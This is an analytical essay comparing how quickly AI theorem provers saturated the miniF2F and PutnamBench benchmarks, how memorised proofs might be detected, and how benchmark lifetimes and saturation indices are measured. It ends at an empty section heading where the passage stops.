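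- On miniF2F the odds went from about 1.9 to 243, a factor of roughly 130.
- On PutnamBench they went from about 0.012 to 1.02, a factor of roughly 80.

(In the PutnamBench thread, Geoffrey Irving suggested this kind of scale for plotting scores against computing power.) These factors are close, given how much a single problem can change them. If Seed-Prover had missed one more miniF2F problem, the first factor would have been 65. Most of the miniF2F result also came from the medium setting, which Chen and colleagues used for PutnamBench, because the heavy setting solved no additional problems in the test half.

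Scores on the two benchmarks therefore rose at about the same pace, even though miniF2F has many public proofs and PutnamBench has almost none. If publication had a strong effect, scores should have risen clearly faster on miniF2F. A weak effect could easily be hidden here, since some of the gain on miniF2F came from repaired statements and two systems are a small sample.

### What else differed between the two

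Provers finished PutnamBench within about two years even though its proofs were private, while miniF2F, whose proofs were public, didn't come to a quick end. It is hard to tell how much longer miniF2F would have lasted with private proofs, or how much sooner PutnamBench would have been finished with public ones, because the two benchmarks also differ in several other ways.

miniF2F was never fully open. According to Yousefzadeh and colleagues, almost half of its problems had no public formal proof before the olympiad release, including most of the olympiad problems, which are among the hardest. For about 42 of the 47 months, provers therefore had few published proofs to copy for the problems that mattered most at the top of the leaderboard. But in May 2024 Rute wrote in Xin's thread that David Renshaw had been posting Lean proofs of most miniF2F problems, and worried that the benchmark was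 already compromised.

The olympiad release also can't explain most of the progress in 2025. In July Seed-Prover solved 243 of the test problems, 78 more than Self-Play Theorem Prover had solved in February. At most 13 of the additional problems had a proof that was new in the release, and DeepSeek-Prover had already proved two of the 13. Chen and colleagues also name three of the hardest problems that Seed-Prover solved, all of which come from the AMC, a contest for American high-school students, and not from an olympiad. These problems are fairly easy on paper, but they require facts about the roots of polynomials that are awkward to use in Lean.

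Informal solutions to PutnamBench's problems were public, so it was not fully closed either. By 2025 this may have been the more important leak. Varambally and colleagues cite an evaluation in which general-purpose models solved about 83% of PutnamBench problems in ordinary prose, while the best publicly available provers solved 13% in Lean. For most of the benchmark, a model could already produce the mathematical argument, and the remaining task was to write it in Lean, which Hilbert was designed to do. Some of the informal proofs Hilbert started from may have been memorized rather than worked out, and its score doesn't separate the two.

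This makes PutnamBench a weak test of secrecy. If the informal solutions supplied much of what provers needed, keeping the formal proofs private withheld only the last step, translating those solutions into formal proofs, which became much easier during 2025. The miniF2F problems also have public informal solutions, so neither benchmark can show what happens when no solution of any kind is available.

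Money is another difference, because spending rose while PutnamBench was still new. In March 2025 Tsoukalas and colleagues paid about $20 to give o3-mini one attempt at every problem, or 3 cents a problem. Aleph's final results cost an average of $74 a problem, according to Logical Intelligence, about 2,400 times as much. miniF2F had existed for more than three years before developers put this kind of effort into formal mathematics, whereas PutnamBench was at most 18 months old. If Aleph's developers had stopped at $100 a problem, they would have reported about three quarters of the benchmark solved, and PutnamBench would have seemed to last longer.

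Finally, even when a benchmark's proofs are private, a developer can still train on those its own system finds. Xin's team did this with the validation half of miniF2F, repeatedly letting DeepSeek-Prover search for proofs and then training it on those that Lean accepted. Scores on that half became so much higher that the team left them out of its paper. A developer could do the same with PutnamBench without breaking the request to keep proofs secret. ByteDance held proofs of 331 PutnamBench problems in July 2025 and could have used them to train the version of Seed-Prover that solved 580 in December. Chen and colleagues had already designed Seed-Prover to store the lemmas and proofs from all its earlier runs on a difficult problem for use in later attempts.

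Keeping proofs private prevents newcomers from copying the leader's, which may slow them down, but it doesn't slow the leader. Since a benchmark's lifetime usually ends when the leader gets close to 100%, a policy that mainly slows everyone else would hardly lengthen it.

An experiment could separate the effect of publication from these differences. The makers of a new benchmark would write proofs of all its problems, publish a randomly chosen half and keep the rest private. Both halves would have the same age and difficulty, and face the same provers with the same budgets. If later provers did better on the half with published proofs, publication would be the likely cause. The March 2025 release came close to this design. The results of the following summer would have been much more informative if Yousefzadeh and colleagues had published proofs for 7 of the 14 olympiad problems, chosen at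 random. Even then, with 7 problems in each group, only a large effect would have been visible.

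## How can one tell a remembered proof from a new one?

By January 2026 provers had solved almost every problem in miniF2F and PutnamBench, but one can't tell from a score how much of it came from memory. Outsiders can seldom inspect the training data, so they have to judge from what a prover writes. They can compare its proof with the published one, rename or reword the problem, change the mathematics in it, or set new problems of the same kind and difficulty.

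### Comparing the proof with the published text

Suppose a prover writes 200 lines of Lean that match an older published proof down to the names of the hypotheses. A proof that long involves many arbitrary choices, such as what to call a hypothesis or which of two facts to prove first. If there are 40 such choices and two independent writers agree on each one half the time, they agree on all 40 about once in a trillion cases (1 in 2⁴⁰). A proof that matches this closely was therefore almost certainly copied, either from memory or from a file the prover opened during the test.

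A short proof that matches the published one is weak evidence that the prover remembered it. Many provers would write the one-line proof that ab ≤ 1 when a² + b² = 2 without having seen it.

If a proof's text differs from the published one, that rules out only word-for-word copying. A prover can take the key lemma from a memorized proof and write new code around it. It can also rename the variables or shorten the text. If it translates a memorized informal proof into Lean, there is no older Lean text to match.

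Comparing the ideas in two proofs instead of their wording doesn't settle whether one was remembered, because people who work independently often have the same idea. Axiom's prover, AxiomProver, worked on the December 2025 Putnam problems while students were sitting the exam, so it had no published solutions to copy. On a problem about colouring the points of the plane, it still found a geometric argument similar to the one Axiom's mathematicians found. But on a problem about 2,025 matrices, the mathematicians turned to algebra, while the prover looked for 2,025 unit vectors in three-dimensional space, each perpendicular only to its neighbours.

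One proof per problem is a small sample. In *AxiomProver solves Putnam 2025*, a discussion of these proofs opened by Zhao (2026), Joseph Myers suggested that each AI should make many independent attempts, so that researchers can compare its range of approaches with that of human entrants. Myers wanted to study how AI systems do mathematics, but the same data could help to detect memorisation. If people have found five approaches to a problem and a prover always uses the published one, the prover has probably seen the published proof.

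These checks require both the earlier proof and the later one. If a later prover trained on a leaked copy of Aleph's PutnamBench proofs, outsiders couldn't detect the copying because they don't have Aleph's proofs for comparison.

### Giving everything a new name

A Lean proof works equally well whatever names its variables and functions have. If changing the names makes a prover do worse, it was using the names, perhaps to recall a proof.

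Li (2026), in *Evaluating the Architectural Reasoning Capabilities of LLM Provers*, obfuscated the Natural Number Game, a set of Lean exercises that builds up arithmetic from a few axioms. The obfuscated version has the same 68 problems, but with random characters in the names of all definitions, axioms and theorems. Li used six noise levels λ, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, and replaced each character with probability λ^2.5, which is about 2% of characters at level 0.2, 28% at level 0.6 and all of them at level 1. Li also inserted and deleted a few characters.

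Each model received the renamed definitions, the theorems proved so far and a list of basic tactics, but couldn't use Mathlib or powerful tactics such as linarith. Li asked each of five models for five proofs of every theorem at every noise level, for a total of 2,040 proofs per model, and checked them in Lean. The p-values in the table are the probabilities of seeing differences at least this large between noise levels if the noise had no effect.

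| Model | Li's category | p-value for accuracy | p-value for time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | general | 0.024 | 0.0004 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | general | 0.0001 | below 0.0001 |
| GPT-5 | reasoning | 0.086 | 0.0001 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | reasoning | 0.157 | below 0.0001 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | prover with reasoning | 0.308 | below 0.0001 |

All five models took longer, and GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also lost accuracy. The reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, showed no significant loss, and neither did DeepSeek-Prover-V2.

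Li concludes that the general models relied on matching familiar patterns and the others on logic. This is plausible, but the evidence is limited. Li charts the accuracies without listing them, so the size of the losses is hard to judge. A p-value of 0.086 doesn't show that GPT-5 lost no accuracy, since five runs per level could easily be too few to detect a moderate drop. The extra time may also be due to the length of the text, since language models usually split random characters into more tokens than ordinary words and so have more to read and write.

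A loss of accuracy doesn't prove that a model had memorised the solutions. People who had never seen the exercises would also do worse without names like "add", which show what a function does. Partial noise sometimes reduced accuracy more than complete noise, which is odd if the names were mainly a cue for recalling proofs. Li suspects that half-familiar names are distracting.

A steady score does not rule out memorisation either, because the renamed axioms still describe ordinary arithmetic. Li concedes that a strong model might recognise it, although none of the models' answers mentioned this.

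### Rewording miniF2F

Olejniczak, Dimitrov and colleagues (2026), in *What are the Right Symmetries for Formal Theorem Proving?*, ran a larger test on miniF2F itself. They reworded each of its 488 problems in 5 to 15 ways, for example by reordering terms or applying simple algebra, making about 5,700 statements in all. Lean verified that each version was equivalent to the original. An ideal prover would be equally likely to prove every version of a problem. The table gives pass@8 on the original statements and on a randomly chosen rewording of each.

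| Prover | Validation half: original | Reworded | Test half: original | Reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-SFT | 57.7% | 51.6% | 51.7% | 47.4% |
| Goedel-Prover-DPO | 58.6% | 53.9% | 52.9% | 49.5% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 78.4% | 71.1% | 61.7% | 59.7% |

Every score fell, which by itself shows only that these provers are sensitive to wording. Some rewordings helped. For example, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 failed in all 64 attempts at one original statement but succeeded in all 16 attempts at a reworded version. The team left reasoning provers out of its main experiments because they write thousands of tokens per proof and would have needed too much computing power.

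The difference between the two halves is better evidence of memorisation. Awkward wording should lower a prover's score about equally on both, but developers use the validation half more freely during development. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 lost 7.3 points on the validation half and 2.0 on the test half. Both Goedel provers also lost more on the validation half, though the difference was smaller. Olejniczak and colleagues attribute the pattern to surface features that the provers were exposed to during development. If they are right, familiarity with the original wording raised DeepSeek-Prover-V2's validation score by about five points. But the halves may differ in other ways, and the gap doesn't show whether the prover remembered whole proofs or was only familiar with the statements.

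A reworded benchmark can test for memorisation only if its problems stay as difficult as the originals. Ospanov and colleagues made many of the problems in the corrected miniF2F harder, so a lower score on it is not evidence of memorisation.

### Changing the mathematics

A prover may recognise a reworded problem and reproduce a memorised solution. A stricter test than rewording is to change the constants so that the memorised answer is wrong.

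In *Putnam-AXIOM*, Gulati, Miranda and colleagues (2025) did this with Putnam problems in ordinary English. They collected 522 problems with a single final answer and wrote programs that generate variations of 100 of them. For 63 problems the programs change the variable names and phrasing, and for the other 37 they also change constants. In one original problem, the task is to count the points with whole-number coordinates from 0 to 2011 that cannot be the end of a certain kind of spiral. The answer is 10,053, and it becomes 23,398 in a variation that raises the limit to 4680.

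The researchers drew five sets of variations at random and averaged the scores. OpenAI's o1-preview answered 51 of the 100 originals and 43 of the variations. GPT-4o fell from 30 to 22, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet barely changed, from 28 to 27. Of the 21 models in the detailed results, 18 did worse on the variations. (The paper's abstract reports a relative drop of 46.8% for o1-preview, which doesn't fit these figures. A fall from 51 to 43 is about 16%.)

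Gulati and colleagues also checked whether the test detects memorisation when it is certainly there. They fine-tuned a model to simulate a leak and compared its accuracy before and after:

- On the original problems, accuracy rose from 23% to 80%.
- On the variations, it rose from 12% to 33%.

The gap between originals and variations grew from 11 points to 47, so a large gap is a good indicator of memorisation. But the leak also raised the score on the variations by 21 points. A developer who trained on the originals would therefore score higher on the "unseen" variations too, partly because most of them only change names and phrasing.

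Changing a constant also leaves the method intact. In both versions of the spiral problem, the answer for an upper limit of N is 5N − 2, so a model that remembers the argument can substitute the new number. The variations can therefore miss models that remember the solution, though they detect those that remember only the answer.

This weakness is worse in Lean. If someone changes the condition a² + b² = 2 to a² + b² = 3 and leaves the conclusion as ab ≤ 1, the theorem becomes false, since ab can now be as large as 3/2. Changing the conclusion to ab ≤ 3/2 makes it true again, but the old one-line proof still works unchanged, so a prover that had memorised it would pass. Longer proofs that mention specific numbers are less likely to still work after such a change.

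*Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) introduces MiniF2F-ALF, which changes numbers and variables in the 244 test statements of miniF2F. Its makers checked that every statement they kept was well-formed in Lean and had Claude Opus 4.5 review it. A well-formed statement can still be false or harder than the original, which can lower a model's score for reasons unrelated to memory. No one appears to have published a similar set for PutnamBench's Lean statements.

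Ineq-Comp, a set of inequalities, pairs each problem with versions whose structure has been slightly transformed. According to *EvolProver* (2025), people find these versions easy but provers often can't prove them. With 32 attempts at each problem, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved 64.8% of the originals and 34.8% of the transformed problems. Some of this gap is due to wording. When Olejniczak and colleagues spread the same number of attempts over several equivalent rewordings, the prover solved 40.8% of the transformed problems. The rest of the gap could come from memorisation or from a limited ability to combine familiar steps, and the scores don't separate the two.

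### The Putnam exam of December 2025

New problems avoid these difficulties, because no one can remember a solution that doesn't exist yet. The best such test in formal mathematics so far is the Putnam exam of 6 December 2025. It had 12 problems, labelled A1 to A6 and B1 to B6, and 4,335 students took part, according to MAA's *Results of the 86th William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition* (2026). (MAA is the Mathematical Association of America, which runs the contest.)

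| System | Language | Solved | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AxiomProver | Lean | 12 | 8 by the end of the exam, 4 in the following days |
| Numina-Lean-Agent | Lean | 12 | announced in January 2026 |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 | Lean | 11 | within 9 hours |
| Aristotle | Lean | 10 | reported with the other Lean results in *MerLean-Prover* (2026) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Rocq | 10 | no internet access, one statement repaired |

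Axiom received each half of the exam from an official proctor after students had started on it. The eight problems that AxiomProver solved that day are the strongest evidence here, because no published solutions existed to train on or look up. It solved the other four (A5, A6, B4 and B6) later, when people could already have posted informal solutions. Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* lists 112 minutes for B4, which would have fitted into the three hours students had for that half. But it also lists 354 minutes for B5, which it counts as solved during the exam, so the figures can't be simple elapsed times and probably add up work that ran in parallel.

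People can also influence a result after they have seen the problems. When Liu announced Numina-Lean-Agent's perfect score, Myers asked who had chosen the different budgets and the special method for A5. Myers would count the result as a genuine AI solution if the developers had frozen the system before the exam, but more as a collaboration between people and AI if they had adjusted it over several attempts. Liu replied that the team had calculated the budgets afterwards and that the agent had decided by itself to split up A5. This reply leaves open whether the developers had frozen the system before the exam.

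Baudart, Lelarge and colleagues (2026), in *Putnam 2025 Problems in Rocq using Opus 4.6 and Rocq-MCP*, took more precautions. They gave the problems to Claude Opus 4.6 in Rocq, a proof language that AI researchers use much less than Lean. The model ran on an isolated machine without web search, and they report that its training data ended in May 2025, seven months before the exam. In 17.7 hours of active computing, it proved every problem except A5 and B6, at a cost of about $1,760.

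One of the ten proofs was trivial at first because of an error in the formal statement. In A3, two players take turns changing a string of digits, and a player who can't move loses. The statement accidentally allowed a strategy of never moving, so Claude could easily prove that the second player wins. The researchers then pointed Claude to Axiom's version of the statement, and it found a real proof in about an hour. A new exam protects against memorisation, but people have to formalise its problems quickly, and faulty statements can inflate the score.

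### What twelve problems can rule out

*Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) reports that its prover solved 580 of 660 PutnamBench problems (88%) and 11 of the 12 problems on the new exam (92%). In the same month, Logical Intelligence reported 637 of 672 (95%) for Aleph. If memorisation had produced most of these high scores, provers should have done much worse on the new exam than they did.

Smaller amounts of inflation are harder to rule out. Suppose a prover has the same chance of solving each new problem, independently of the others. The table shows how often it would do as well as Seed-Prover 1.5 or AxiomProver.

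| True success rate on new problems | Chance of at least 11 out of 12 | Chance of 12 out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 88% | 57% | 22% |
| 80% | 27% | 7% |
| 70% | 9% | 1% |
| 60% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 0.3% | 0.02% |

If memory had added 28 points to Seed-Prover 1.5's PutnamBench score, making its true rate 60%, it would have had only a 2% chance of solving 11 or more problems. If memory had added 8 points, that result would be unremarkable. Researchers would need about 170 new problems, or 14 years of Putnam exams, for a five-point gap to be twice the standard error.

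The comparison isn't quite fair, either. ByteDance allowed up to 40 days of computing on an H20 chip for each new problem, but only 10 for each PutnamBench problem. The January 2026 leaderboard reprinted in *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) also gives the figure of 10. The extra computing could have hidden a drop in the score on the new problems. ByteDance's team had also used 200 PutnamBench problems to compare versions of the prover during training, which can raise a score slightly without any memorised proofs.

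Errors in PutnamBench have the opposite effect, since unprovable statements lower a prover's score. In the discussion *Seed Prover 1.5 proves 11 / 12 Putnam 2025 in 9 hours* (Zheng, 2025), Myers wondered whether some of the unsolved problems were impossible as stated. A member of the team replied that a language model had flagged some statements as faulty, but that people had hardly checked the results. If all 28 statements corrected during Aleph's runs had been unprovable, Seed-Prover 1.5 would have solved about 92% of the rest, the same share as on the new exam.

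Exam difficulty also varies from year to year. The top human score was 90 out of 120 in 2024, according to VentureBeat, and 110 in 2025, according to the MAA. A lower score on a new exam may therefore reflect its difficulty rather than an inflated benchmark score, while an easy exam can hide inflation. The Seed-Prover 1.5 paper describes PutnamBench as easier on average than the 2024 exam, so the good result on a recent exam is somewhat more reassuring.

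Researchers can write their own problems to get a larger sample, but then they have to match the difficulty of the originals. *Putnam-like dataset summary* (2025) describes a set of such problems that was slightly easier than the real 2024 exam, judging by AI models' scores on both. Because those scores were used to compare difficulty, they can't also be used to detect memorisation.

An earlier comparison with olympiad problems had similar flaws. The first *Seed-Prover* proved 78% of 155 past IMO problems and, with help from a separate geometry program, solved five of the six from 2025. Its developers took this as a sign of consistent ability across all years. But three of the five solutions needed the heavy setting, while problems from before 2017 were tried only on the light and medium settings.

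Axiom released its Putnam proofs in January 2026, so a model trained after that may have seen them. *MerLean-Prover* reported 12 out of 12 in May. In November, *Eureka* (2026) reported the same score for a system built on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a model that anyone can download. These results are weaker evidence of new proofs than AxiomProver's eight, unless the models' training data ended before the exam. The *Eureka* system also proved five of the six problems on the 2026 IMO, compared with 99.7% of PutnamBench. Six problems from a different contest are too few to show what caused the gap. By 6 December 2026, no developer had published results from that year's Putnam exam.

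## How is a benchmark's lifetime measured, and do public benchmarks have shorter ones?

miniF2F and PutnamBench are only two benchmarks, and they differ in too many ways to show how publication affects a benchmark's lifetime. Other researchers have studied dozens or even thousands of benchmarks at once. However, they don't agree on when a benchmark's life ends.

Truong, Wang and colleagues write in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* that GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests from 2018, saturated within a year of its launch. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) puts GLUE's lifetime at about two years, and that of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, at about four. Scores on SuperGLUE, GLUE's harder successor, passed the human level in 18 months, according to *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026). In Epoch AI's podcast *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*,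 the host says most benchmarks last a matter of months and very good ones a year or two. These figures use different definitions of lifetime, so a difference of a year may only reflect how it was measured.

### Time to a fixed score or a human score

The comparison of miniF2F with PutnamBench counted the months until a prover scored 99%. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025) uses a lower threshold, a score of 80% by at least one family of models. Models had reached it on 27 of the 52 benchmarks in the paper's sample, including nearly all the benchmarks released before 2025. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) sets the threshold at 90%.

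The choice of bar can change a benchmark's measured lifetime by more than a year. MMLU appeared in 2020. GPT-4 scored 86.4% on it in 2023, and OpenAI's o1 scored 91.8% in late 2024, so MMLU lasted about three years with a bar of 80% and about four with a bar of 90%. A high bar may also be impossible to reach. For example, no system could have scored 99% on the original test half of miniF2F.

Other researchers use human performance as the threshold. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) reprints a chart showing AI models going from near-random answers to expert level on PhD-level science questions within 15 months. A human threshold is easier to explain to the public than 80% or 90%, but researchers must decide which humans to use. The best Putnam exam entrants score far higher than most of the others, so "human level" could mean very different scores. Akhtar and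 colleagues add that many benchmarks have no reliable human score, and that a benchmark can still distinguish between models after they have overtaken people.

Any fixed bar also makes it hard to measure the lifetime of a benchmark that no model has passed yet. Suppose three benchmarks came out in the same month. Models passed the bar on two of them after 6 and 10 months, and the third is still unbeaten after 22. The average lifetime of the first two is 8 months, but the average for all three is at least 12.7. Statisticians call the third lifetime censored, meaning that only its minimum is known. Leaving out censored benchmarks makes lifetimes look too short, especially for recent releases.

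### Time until scores stop rising

*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) is the largest study of this kind. It tracked the record score over time on each of 3,765 language and computer vision benchmarks, using results from Papers With Code, a public database of benchmark scores.

To compare benchmarks with different scales, they expressed each new record as a share of all the progress so far:

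r = (new record − previous record) / (latest record − first record)

If the successive record scores on a benchmark are 50%, 60%, 64% and 65%, the three improvements make up 67%, 27% and 7% of the total gain. Most of the progress came early, and the curve has nearly flattened.

The researchers had a program sort 1,079 record curves by shape. Each curve had at least five records spread over at least a year.

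| Shape of the curve | Number of curves | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous growth | 460 | 43% |
| Early rise, then little change | 378 | 35% |
| Little change, then a late jump | 241 | 22% |

A flat curve doesn't show why progress stopped. Ott and colleagues give three possible reasons: the benchmark may have reached its ceiling, the technology may be stuck, or researchers may have lost interest. A flat curve also doesn't prove that progress is over, because scores on those 241 benchmarks jumped after first levelling off. PutnamBench had such a jump in the middle of 2025.

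Missing data can also make a curve look flat. Ott and colleagues checked a random sample of papers and estimated that the database held about a third of all record results. That estimate is rough because the sample contained only 14 papers with new records. The true share could easily be a fifth or a half.

Another way to date a benchmark's end is by the last year in which anyone reported a result on it. Ott and colleagues call benchmarks with no later results disbanded. They found the most in 2021, the last full year of their data, but warn that this is partly an artefact, because a benchmark with no results yet for the latest period looks disbanded even if people are still using it. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 report no MMLU score. The most likely reason is that the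 benchmark is saturated, but a company may also leave out a score to save money or because it doesn't suit its marketing.

### Time until the best systems look alike

A benchmark used to rank systems reaches the end of its life when it can no longer separate them. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* measures this by the standard deviation of scores among models released around the same time. The standard deviation falls to zero when all of those models score the same.

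*Benchmark Health Index* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines several measures, using data on 158 benchmarks and 117 models released between 2025 and April 2026. The first is the share of model pairs whose scores on a benchmark differ by more than 2% of the observed range. The second covers the remaining headroom, with more weight given to strong models, and the average score projected 30 days ahead along a straight line. The third is how many capable models report a score on the benchmark.

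A benchmark can score high on one component and low on another. HumanEval, an old set of programming problems, gets a perfect 1.0 for separating pairs of models, but its headroom score is only 0.17. Only four models in the data had a reported result on it, and the 2% threshold shrinks with the range of scores, so small gaps between them counted. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many disciplines, ranked first overall, with a headroom score of 0.63.

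### The index of Akhtar and colleagues

Akhtar and colleagues try to measure a benchmark's loss of ranking power with a single number, based on how large the gap between the best and fifth-best scores is compared with the noise.

Let s₁ be the best score, s₅ the fifth best, and n the number of test items. The calculation has four steps:

1. Replace n with an effective sample size, n^α, where α is between 0 and 1. The default is α = 0.5, which is the square root of n.
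2. Estimate the standard error of the difference between the two scores: SE = √( s₁(1 − s₁)/n^α + s₅(1 − s₅)/n^α ).
3. Divide the gap by the standard error: R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE.
4. Convert the result into an index between 0 and 1: S = exp(−R²).

The index is 1 if the five models have equal scores, 0.37 if the gap is one standard error, and 0.02 if it is two. Akhtar and colleagues call a value of at least 0.9 very high saturation, 0.7 to 0.9 high, 0.3 to 0.7 moderate, 0.01 to 0.3 low, and below 0.01 very low.

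Suppose a benchmark has 400 items, the best model scores 0.90 and the fifth-best scores 0.86.

| | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective number of items | 20 | 400 |
| Standard error of the difference | 0.103 | 0.023 |
| R | 0.39 | 1.74 |
| Index | 0.86 (high) | 0.05 (low) |

The value of α therefore determines whether this benchmark counts as saturated. With α = 1, the formula in step 2 is the standard one for two independent samples. Akhtar and colleagues chose 0.5 so that the index would not depend too strongly on the size of the test. The drawback is that a test with 400 items counts as if it had 20.

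They print the full calculation for five real benchmarks, which makes it possible to redo it with α = 1:

| Benchmark | Items | Gap between first and fifth | Index at α = 0.5 | Index at α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 points | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 points | 0.77 | below 0.01 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 points | 0.55 | below 0.01 |
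| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 points | 0.22 | below 0.01 |

The order of the five stays the same, but all five change category, so the index is better for comparing benchmarks than for counting how many are saturated. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) also uses α = 0.5 to add seven writing benchmarks to the data.

Treating α = 1 as the correct value would be a mistake. If only five models existed, all equally good and with independent errors, luck alone would typically put the first about 1.6 standard errors ahead of the fifth. With α = 1, the index would then be around 0.07, so a benchmark that could no longer rank these models would count as barely saturated. With α = 0.5 and 400 items, the index would be about 0.87, which reflects the saturation much better.

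But α = 0.5 errs in the other direction when a test is large. If two models score 90.0% and 87.5% on 10,000 items, the gap is more than five ordinary standard errors, so it is almost certainly real, yet the index is still 0.73, which counts as high. Both settings also ignore that the models answer the same questions. If those questions happen to be easy, they tend to raise every model's score, so the true noise in the gap is usually smaller than the formula's estimate. Comparing the models question by question would solve this, but public leaderboards rarely include each model's answers to individual questions.

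### Ceilings and front-runners

Akhtar and colleagues' definition of saturation requires that the top models be statistically alike and that their scores be near the ceiling, but the index measures only the first. The real ceiling of most benchmarks is unknown, so Akhtar and colleagues use the best score so far instead, and by that standard the leading model is always at the ceiling.

LiveBench has the highest index of the five, 0.99, yet its best score was only about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation, which a new kind of model could end. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes a similar pattern in tests of tax, mortgage processing, corporate finance and legal reasoning, where scores range from 60% to 90% and as little as three points separate the top 15 models.

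The index can also stay low when one system has solved nearly all of a benchmark. In January 2026 Aleph had solved 99.4% of PutnamBench, while Hilbert had solved 70%. Even if the fifth-best system had matched Hilbert, its gap to Aleph would have kept the index near zero. A value that low indicates a benchmark far from the end of its lifetime, but PutnamBench's lifetime had already ended under the 99% rule.

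Whether publishing proofs shortens a benchmark's life can therefore depend on whether that life is measured by the leader's results or by those of the top five together. Keeping proofs private hardly slows the leader, but publishing them could help the other four catch up, which would raise the index even if the leader gained nothing.

### What the 60 benchmarks show

Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 text-only benchmarks. They started with 190 that major developers had used in reports between January 2022 and November 2025, and kept those that appeared in at least five reports and had clear rules and good leaderboard data. They added some to fill gaps, such as tests in several languages. Twenty-three researchers recorded each benchmark's properties, including its age, size, languages and known faults.

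They found that 29 of the 60 had high or very high saturation, including 14 in the very high category. These counts use α = 0.5 and would be much lower with α = 1.

Older benchmarks were somewhat more saturated. Of those released within the past two years, 42.9% had high or very high saturation, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. The average index was 0.51 for the younger group and 0.60 for the older. The trend is not statistically significant by itself, as expected in a sample this small. If each group had about 20 benchmarks, the 11.6-point difference would have a standard error of about 15 points.

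They also fitted a regression that estimates the effect of each property while holding the others constant. Age and test set size were the most consistent predictors, with a higher index for older benchmarks and a lower one for those with larger test sets. Citations and appearances in developers' reports added little once the regression accounted for age, and multiple-choice benchmarks did not clearly differ from those where models write their own answers.

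The link between large tests and low saturation is partly arithmetic, because the formula for the index includes test size. The same scores of 0.90 and 0.86 give an index of 0.86 on 400 items but 0.47 on 10,000. A larger test has the real benefit that it can detect smaller differences, but this doesn't mean that models take longer to solve it.

Other patterns are hard to separate from age. Forty of the benchmarks had documented faults, such as wrong answers or contamination, and these were more saturated than the other 20. They were also older, averaging 51.5 months against 30.9. Models may learn to exploit the faults, or people may have had more time to find faults in the older benchmarks.

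The way the researchers chose benchmarks may have hidden part of the effect of age. If models solved a benchmark within months and everyone then stopped using it, it would probably never have appeared in five developers' reports. The old benchmarks in the sample are those that people kept using, so they probably lasted unusually well.

### Public and private test sets

Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between 52 public benchmarks and 8 private ones (56 and 4 in another version of the paper), although they had expected the public ones to saturate faster. Privacy had no reliable effect in their joint model either. In slides for the ICML conference, they list private test sets under "myth busting" and say these offer no protection once developers know what kind of questions to expect.

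Eight private benchmarks are too few to support so strong a conclusion. If each benchmark is classed as either saturated or not, 29 of the 60 are saturated. The table gives the probability that, if privacy made no difference, chance alone would leave so few of the private benchmarks saturated.

| Saturated private benchmarks | If 8 are private | If 4 are private |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 6% |
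| At most one | 3% | 33% |
| At most two | 15% | 72% |

With four private benchmarks, no outcome could have shown a protective effect at the usual 5% standard, even if none had been saturated. With eight, the result would meet that standard only if at most one were saturated. If privacy really cut the rate of saturation from about a half to a quarter, a test with eight private benchmarks would detect this only a little more than a third of the time.

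Comparing the index values directly uses more of the information, but it would still reliably detect only a large difference. Suppose the index has a standard deviation of 0.35, which is plausible for values that cover most of the range from 0 to 1. The true difference between the averages would then have to be about 0.37 with eight private benchmarks, or about 0.5 with four, for the comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The study could therefore easily have missed an effect of secrecy several times as large as the gap it observed between the youngest and oldest benchmarks, which was only 0.09.

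The researchers can reasonably conclude from this finding that keeping a test set private doesn't guarantee protection, but not that it has no effect. If private test sets were a dependable protection, nearly all the private benchmarks would have had a low index, and a sample of eight would probably have been enough to show it.

The explanation in the slides, that developers learn what the questions are like, is plausible because a developer who knows that a hidden test contains school algebra can train on other school algebra problems. But the study didn't measure what developers knew about each benchmark or when they learned it, so the explanation remains a hypothesis.

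Akhtar and colleagues judged whether a benchmark was private by whether people could get the test items and the correct answers. The correct answer to a multiple-choice question may be a single letter, while a formal proof can run to more than a thousand lines. Truong and colleagues divide a benchmark's content more finely, into questions, answer keys, the marking rule and the method of adding up the marks, but they don't list worked solutions either. miniF2F and PutnamBench would probably both count as public in the 60-benchmark study, because anyone can download their statements and Lean checks proofs without an answer key. The study compares open tests with closed ones, whereas the dispute about PutnamBench is over whether an open test should also publish its solutions.

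A private benchmark may not stay private once people use it. Truong and colleagues point out that testing a company's model through its online service means sending the company the questions, which it could keep for training. If some of the eight private benchmarks leaked this way, the study compared public benchmarks with partly public ones, which would make any benefit of secrecy harder to detect.

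Finally, the index describes a benchmark on a single day. Suppose a public benchmark saturated after one year and a private one after four, and a researcher looks at both in the fifth year. Both have a high index, which doesn't show that the private one lasted three years longer. Comparing benchmarks this way can miss even a large difference in lifetimes, particularly among old benchmarks.

### A study of lifetimes

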